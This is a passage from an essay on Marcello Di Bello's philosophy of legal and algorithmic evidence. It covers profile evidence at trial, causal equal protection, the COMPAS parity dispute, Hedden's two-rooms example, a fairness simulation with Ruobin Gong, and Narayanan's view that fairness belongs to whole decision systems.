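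The principle can also require courts to take race into account. Suppose segregation means that innocent black people are more often near crime scenes, so witnesses misidentify them more often. Di Bello and colleagues would still allow eyewitness testimony, but would have jurors give the same testimony less weight against a black defendant, to offset the higher risk of misidentification.

Under this narrower principle, Di Bello and O'Neil lose some of what they wanted. A defendant from a rich family who grew up with violence has no complaint, although his risk in the example is 10%. The gene variant would also be acceptable as evidence, unless it was connected with race or another socially salient trait. In 2020, Di Bello and O'Neil had used the variant to show that a profile can be objectionable even if it does not pick out a socially salient group.

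It is also unclear whether the repair works for the footprint. Shoe size depends partly on sex, so the principle might seem to forbid the evidence. Di Bello and colleagues reply that the incriminating fact is the match between the defendant's feet and the prints. In their causal diagram, shoe size affects the match only through the crime, so it has no effect if we assume the defendant is innocent. But even an innocent man matches the size 10 prints only if he has size 10 feet. The diagram therefore seems to need an arrow directly from shoe size to the match, which brings the problem back. The best answer may still be the one from 2020, that nobody could have known beforehand which size would matter.

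### This crime, or a crime of this type?

Both versions of the fairness argument assume that a profile can tell the jury something about guilt. In their 2026 paper, Di Bello and colleagues deny this. Their argument has three premises:

1. At a criminal trial, the hypothesis of guilt must be specific, typically including when, where and how the crime took place and who committed it.
2. Evidence is probative of guilt only if it raises the probability of that specific hypothesis.
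3. Profile evidence does not raise it, or does so only minimally.

The first premise recalls Di Bello's earlier demand for a specific accusation, but here the conclusion is that a profile has no value even as supporting evidence. The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The 95% figure describes opium smugglers in general. To calculate a likelihood ratio for the Vue brothers, a court would need the probability that the people who committed this particular offence were Hmong. Di Bello and colleagues say this probability, the numerator of the ratio, is unknown.

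The obvious objection is that a court without better information should use what it has and put the numerator at 95%. They reply that this assumes, without justification, that the figure for all crimes of a type also holds for a particular one. Burglaries differ in place, time and method, and different people commit them. They compare the general figure to a witness's identification when nobody knows how far away she was or how good the light was. In their view, the court should admit that it cannot tell whether her testimony is evidence at all, rather than assume average conditions.

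Di Bello made a similar claim about naked statistics in 2019, and *Decision-theoretic and risk-based approaches to naked statistical evidence* (2020) contains the objection that his analysis would also apply to eyewitnesses. According to the 2026 comparison, this is true of witnesses the court knows nothing about. In practice, though, a lawyer can ask a witness about the lighting, and a court could also ask for statistics on burglaries more like the one in question.

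Their own numerical example does not help them much. They imagine four equally common kinds of burglary, in which 40%, 70%, 90% and 95% of the burglars have previous convictions, compared with 1% of the population. The average is about 74%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 74. For a daytime burglary in a wealthy area, the right figure is 40%, so the ratio falls to 40. That is a large correction, but a ratio of 40 is still strong evidence. A court that did not know which kind of burglary it was dealing with would still know that the ratio was between 40 and 95.

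The same is true of the opium figures. For Hmong ancestry to be irrelevant, the numerator would have to fall from 95% to about 6%. Since 95% is an average, no more than about 5% of the smuggling cases can belong to categories where the share is that low. Not knowing the numerator therefore makes the strength of the evidence uncertain, but it doesn't make the evidence worthless. Later in the paper, Di Bello and colleagues say that the specific ratio is close to one, but their argument doesn't support a claim that strong.

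They also imagine a man who is 50% likely, on the evidence, to have committed a particular burglary. The court then learns for certain that he commits a burglary at some point in his life. They do not see how this would make him more likely to have committed the one he is charged with. But if he is guilty, he is certain to have committed a burglary. If only 2% of innocent suspects ever commit one, and the court learns nothing about which burglary he committed, the probability of his guilt rises from 50% to about 98%.

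There may be a better argument for their conclusion in the Vue case, based on the denominator of the likelihood ratio. They set the probability that an innocent suspect is Hmong at 6%, as if he were a random resident. But the even odds already reflect the package, so the relevant innocent people are those with some connection to an apartment that receives opium from Thailand. Many of them would be friends or relatives of the smugglers, which is the kind of story the brothers told in their defense. If most smugglers are Hmong, most of these innocent people probably are too, and the likelihood ratio could be close to one.

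The 2026 view departs from the 2020 one. Di Bello and O'Neil objected to profile evidence because rational jurors would be right to give it weight, which would put innocent people who fit the profile at greater risk of conviction. If it has no weight, rational jurors will ignore it, and the unfairness will arise only when jurors mistakenly rely on it. Di Bello and colleagues also no longer treat the difference between predictive and diagnostic evidence as central. A motive is predictive, but it is acceptable because it can connect the defendant with a particular crime, for example through a documented conflict with the victim.

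People object less to profiles in pretrial decisions, when judges consider a defendant's age, employment or criminal record before releasing him. Di Bello and O'Neil conjecture that this is partly because the judge is estimating the risk of any future offence, so a general statistic is relevant. This would explain why such evidence is informative before trial, but not whether using it is fair. A defendant who would not have reoffended may still face a higher risk of detention because he fits a profile. Di Bello and O'Neil had limited their argument to the decision about guilt.

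## Risk scores and error rates: from trials to algorithms

Di Bello studied predictions of this kind with Ruobin Gong, a statistician at Rutgers University. In *Informational richness and its impact on algorithmic fairness* (2023), they credit a 2019 summer school on the philosophy of statistics at Virginia Tech with making their collaboration possible. His CV lists a talk at Rutgers that November, "Is Algorithmic Fairness Possible?", and a joint talk with Gong at the Australian National University a year later. At Arizona State he taught "Ethics, Big Data and AI" in the fall of 2020 and "Algorithmic Fairness" in the fall of 2021. In November 2022 he and Giulia Lasagni spoke at the law faculty in Lisbon on "Artificial Intelligence for Judges".

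Algorithmic decision-making was close to Di Bello's earlier subject, legal evidence. A predictive algorithm uses facts about a person, such as age, income and criminal record, and data about other people to estimate how likely that person is to reoffend, default on a loan or fall ill. Di Bello and Gong call this "a very sophisticated form of profile evidence", because it combines many correlations between traits and outcomes. Such evidence can count against a loan applicant who would have repaid but resembles people who did not, just as an old conviction can count against an innocent burglary defendant.

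### COMPAS and two kinds of parity

Many US states and localities use a program called COMPAS to help officials decide on bail, sentencing and parole. It uses answers to a series of questions to predict whether a person will reoffend, and race is not one of its inputs. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Defenders of COMPAS used a different measure of fairness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains, black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

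ProPublica complained that the algorithm violated classification parity, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. The algorithm should flag the same share of the people in each group who will not reoffend, and miss the same share of those who will. The algorithm's defenders relied on predictive parity, which requires a given prediction to be correct equally often in each group. If 80% of the white defendants labelled high risk go on to reoffend, so should 80% of the black defendants with that label.

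Computer scientists soon proved that an imperfect algorithm cannot generally satisfy both criteria when the base rate, the share of people who reoffend, differs between groups. A high-risk label is a piece of evidence, and its likelihood ratio is the share of future reoffenders who receive it divided by the share of other people who receive it. Classification parity makes both shares equal across groups, so the label has the same likelihood ratio in each. By Bayes' theorem, if the prior odds of reoffending differ between groups, the posterior odds for people labeled high-risk must differ too.

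Suppose half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend, and an algorithm flags 80% of future reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in each group. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in both groups.

- Group A: prior odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, so the label is correct 80% of the time.
- Group B: prior odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 1, so the label is correct only 50% of the time.

For the label to be correct 80% of the time in group B, its likelihood ratio there would have to be 16. The developers could achieve this by cutting the false positive rate in group B to 5%. But then a person who will not reoffend would be four times as likely to get the label in group A as in group B, the sort of disparity ProPublica objected to.

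The theorem does not rule out accurate scores with equal error rates, and Di Bello and Gong mention a 2021 proof that the two are compatible. In the example before the correction, the algorithm could give flagged people a score of 80% in group A and 50% in group B, and give the others 20% and about 6%. All four scores would be accurate, and a threshold of 30% would produce the equal error rates. But the label "high risk" cannot mean the same thing in both groups, since it would correspond to a risk of 80% in group A and 50% in group B.

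The theorem also does not explain why base rates differ. Developers often use arrest data as a stand-in for offences, so a difference in policing can look like a difference in crime. Even accurate data may reflect past injustice. Di Bello and Gong set both problems aside to ask what would be wrong with an algorithm if its data were sound.

### Hedden's two rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that violating either parity need not be unfair. He imagined that each person carries a biased coin, which settles whether that person will commit a crime, and that an algorithm knows the exact bias of every coin. The people are in two rooms. Suppose each room holds twenty people. In the first, ten have a 0.9 chance of offending and ten have a 0.1 chance. In the second, the chances are 0.6 and 0.4. If the algorithm flags everyone above 0.5, the expected results are:

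| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, will offend | 9 | 6 |
| Flagged, will not offend | 1 | 4 |
| Not flagged, will offend | 1 | 4 |
| Not flagged, will not offend | 9 | 6 |

Ten people in each room will not offend. The algorithm flags one of them in the first room and four in the second, for false positive rates of 1/10 and 4/10. Predictive parity fails as well, since a flag is correct 90% of the time in the first room and 60% in the second. Both disparities arise because the second room has more people whose chances of offending are close to even, and they are harder to classify. The base rates are equal, so they cannot explain the disparities.

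Still, nobody in the second room seems to have a complaint, since moving to the other room would not change anyone's coin or score. Hedden concluded that fairness requires neither parity, although he thinks a score should mean the same thing in every group. The philosopher Lily Hu replies that an imperfect algorithm can meet this condition for one pair of groups, such as men and women, but not for every group its subjects belong to.

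Di Bello and Gong agree with Hedden that the algorithm is fair. Their explanation is that it has all the information there is about each person, so it could not do better for anyone. But they think the case is too artificial to settle what fairness requires in practice. The rooms have no effect on the coins, whereas race or gender can affect a person's income or education. Real algorithms also never have access to a person's exact chances. Unequal error rates that are harmless in Hedden's rooms might be unfair when an algorithm has only partial information.

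### A simulation with twenty attributes

Di Bello and Gong therefore built a simulation in which group membership matters and the algorithm has only some of the relevant information. They used it to study what they call conscientiousness. A doctor who considers all of a patient's relevant symptoms is more conscientious than one who considers a few, and predictions can differ in the same way. They measured conscientiousness mainly by informational richness, the number of relevant features a prediction uses.

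Each simulated person has 20 numerical attributes, which could stand for things like income and age. A formula weights the attributes, adds them up and assigns the outcome to anyone whose total is high enough. The formula is the same for everyone and ignores group membership, but eight of the attributes are distributed differently in the two groups, so the outcome is more common in one group.

The algorithm has to estimate the formula from examples. Di Bello and Gong used probit regression, a standard method for turning a weighted sum of attributes into a probability. They fitted a series of models, starting with no predictors and adding more until all 20 were included, and tested each model on people it had not been trained on. In the main version, they trained the models on 100,000 people.

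Adding predictors improved accuracy and predictive parity. Classification parity was perfect with no predictors, when the model treats everyone alike and is least accurate, and with all 20, when it makes no mistakes. In between, an extra predictor sometimes narrowed the gap in error rates and sometimes widened it.

The direction of the gap could also change. When Di Bello and Gong left out the eight group-dependent attributes, the group with more positive outcomes had the lower false positive rate and the higher false negative rate, the opposite of the pattern in the COMPAS dispute. This makes sense because a person in that group who avoids the outcome despite unfavorable values on the omitted attributes will tend to have favorable values on the remaining ones, so the model will rate that person as low risk.

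These results come from invented data and one family of models. The main version was also bound to achieve predictive parity once all 20 predictors were included, because a model with all of them is always right. Di Bello and Gong also tried a version in which the attributes fix only the probability of the outcome, as in Hedden's example. Accuracy and both parities got worse, and some disparity between the groups remained even with every predictor included. They suggest that developers should then try to reduce disparity to near this unavoidable level, which adding predictors can still help them do.

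### Should error rates be equal?

Di Bello and Gong conclude that classification parity deserves little weight. Their first reason is that pursuing it can conflict with accuracy. A developer could achieve parity by tossing a fair coin for each person, or might have to throw away useful information to get closer to it.

It is also easy to manipulate. If a bank's algorithm rejects too many creditworthy applicants from one group, the bank can recruit more obviously creditworthy applicants from that group. This lowers the group's false positive rate, but the bank is no more careful with the people who were already applying. Predictive parity has a similar weakness. If an algorithm gave everybody in one group a score of 70% and everybody in another a score of 40%, simply because those are the base rates, the scores would be correct on average but hardly fair.

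Di Bello and Gong's second reason is that unequal error rates do not show that any individual faces a higher risk of error because of his group. Two people with the same predictive features get the same classification, whichever groups they belong to. The higher error rate applies to an average member of the group, but the algorithm uses more specific information about each person.

Finally, they argue that unequal error rates do not always hurt the disadvantaged group. If a bank wrongly rejects applicants from a poor minority less often than applicants from the majority, it violates classification parity but may help to undo an old injustice. This is a good objection to requiring equal error rates even when the difference favors the disadvantaged group, but it is a much weaker reply to ProPublica, which complained that the errors fell more heavily on black defendants.

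In their 2024 preprint, Di Bello and colleagues add that a biased system can have equal error rates. They adapt an example in which jurors convict black defendants more readily than white defendants on the same evidence, while prosecutors charge black people even when the evidence is weak. Suppose the jurors convict 20% of innocent black defendants and 10% of innocent white defendants when the evidence is strong, and nobody when it is weak. If half of the innocent black defendants and none of the innocent white defendants face weak evidence, the false positive rate is 10% for both groups. The acquittals in the weak cases lower the rate for black defendants enough to mask the jurors' bias.

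Di Bello and Gong would rather have developers improve the information they use, but they recognize that this has limits. The more features an algorithm uses, the fewer people share any particular combination of them, and the less reliable its estimates become. In the simulation, models trained on only 100 people were less accurate. Collecting more data costs money and intrudes on people's privacy, and it may not improve a badly designed model.

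Deciding whose data to collect is also difficult. The simulated models needed fewer predictors to reach a given accuracy in one group than in the other, so Di Bello and Gong suggest that being equally conscientious might mean using more predictors for some groups. But elsewhere in the article they decline to recommend gathering extra data only about selected groups, because this could increase surveillance of people who are already marginalized. They do not say how to choose between less accurate predictions and closer surveillance.

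### Same features, different histories

Di Bello and Gong's claim that people with the same features face the same risk is hard to reconcile with causal equal protection, the principle Di Bello later defended with Cangiotti and Loi. Applying that principle requires considering what features a person would have had if he had belonged to another group.

The earlier example of poverty and childhood violence shows how both can be right. Di Bello and Gong would compare an innocent poor man with an innocent rich man when both were exposed to violence. Each faces a 10% risk of conviction, so poverty makes no difference. But poverty makes exposure more likely, and a comparison that includes this effect shows that poverty raises the overall risk from 3.6% to 6.8%.

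In the 2024 preprint, Di Bello and colleagues first consider comparing people under the most specific description available to the algorithm, as Di Bello had done with Gong. They then revise the rule to hold a feature fixed only if the protected trait did not cause it. Suppose an algorithm relies on age, and Muslims in some country are younger on average because many are recent immigrants. Being Muslim does not make anyone younger, so age is held fixed and the algorithm satisfies the rule. If the algorithm relies on income, and employers discriminate against a minority, income is not held fixed. An innocent member of the minority can then say that he would probably have earned more, and had a lower risk score, if he had not belonged to it.

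The two papers can therefore assign the same probabilities and still differ on who has a complaint. Under causal equal protection, only the poor man in the example has one, not the rich man. Di Bello and Gong see a fairness concern whenever innocent people with incriminating features are more likely to be misclassified than innocent people without them, even within the same group. Their view would cover both men and is closer to the broad principle Di Bello had defended with O'Neil.

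They also recommend different remedies. Di Bello and Gong would add predictors so that the algorithm can distinguish more of the harmless people from the dangerous ones. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi hold that even an accurate predictor can cause unfairness if a protected trait influences it. Jurors can correct for bias in a witness's identification by giving it less weight, and they lose no accuracy if the correction is right. But income may predict crime equally well for everyone. Removing the influence of minority status then means dropping income or relying on it less, which makes the predictions worse. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi leave the details of this trade-off to further work.

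Applying causal equal protection also requires knowing what caused what. Conviction rates cannot show this, since in the earlier example they were the same whether poverty caused the exposure to violence or was only correlated with it. Finding out would take other evidence about how poverty affects childhood.

The causal question itself is unclear when it concerns race. Imagining a defendant of a different race could mean changing only his skin color, or also his neighborhood, schooling and family history. Di Bello and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that changing someone's race would probably change other characteristics, because race is embedded in the structure of society. Their principle counts such changes as effects of race. This works for hiring discrimination, where an employer reacts to an applicant's race and the applicant's income falls. It works less well if living in a certain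 kind of neighborhood is part of what belonging to a race means in that society, because race is then not a separate cause of living there.

### From scores to decisions

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks much of this debate wrongly focuses on the statistical properties of the algorithm. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that fairness belongs to a whole system of decisions, including the officials who use the scores and the institution they work for, and that one can learn little about what happens to people from the algorithm's statistical properties alone.

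His best evidence comes from Kentucky, where the introduction of risk assessments benefited white defendants more than black defendants. The assessments were no more biased than the judges had been, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within each county, releases of black and white defendants rose by similar amounts. No measure of parity in the scores would have revealed this pattern. That is a problem for Di Bello and Gong, who say parity is a plausible measure of fairness on the assumption that differences in an algorithm's performance lead to differences in how people fare.

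Causal equal protection handles the Kentucky case better, because it can apply to the final decision. One could ask whether a harmless defendant's race affects his risk of detention through the county he lives in and the judge he faces there. But causal equal protection still only compares defendants with one another. Narayanan asks whether COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Detaining people for crimes they have not yet committed may wrong them even if the risk of error is the same for everyone.

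He cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, so that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to detain. Others may weigh liberty and safety differently, but neither predictive parity nor informational richness helps decide where the threshold should be.

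US law leaves a lot of room for these tools. In their 2026 paper, Di Bello and colleagues note that pretrial risk assessments may use profiles as long as this does not amount to racial profiling. Judges can also depart from the scores. In one study Narayanan describes, 10% of judges made better predictions than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they had information it lacked. That fits Di Bello and Gong's emphasis on information. But judges also override scores because they think a young defendant is less to blame, and a more accurate prediction would not address that concern.
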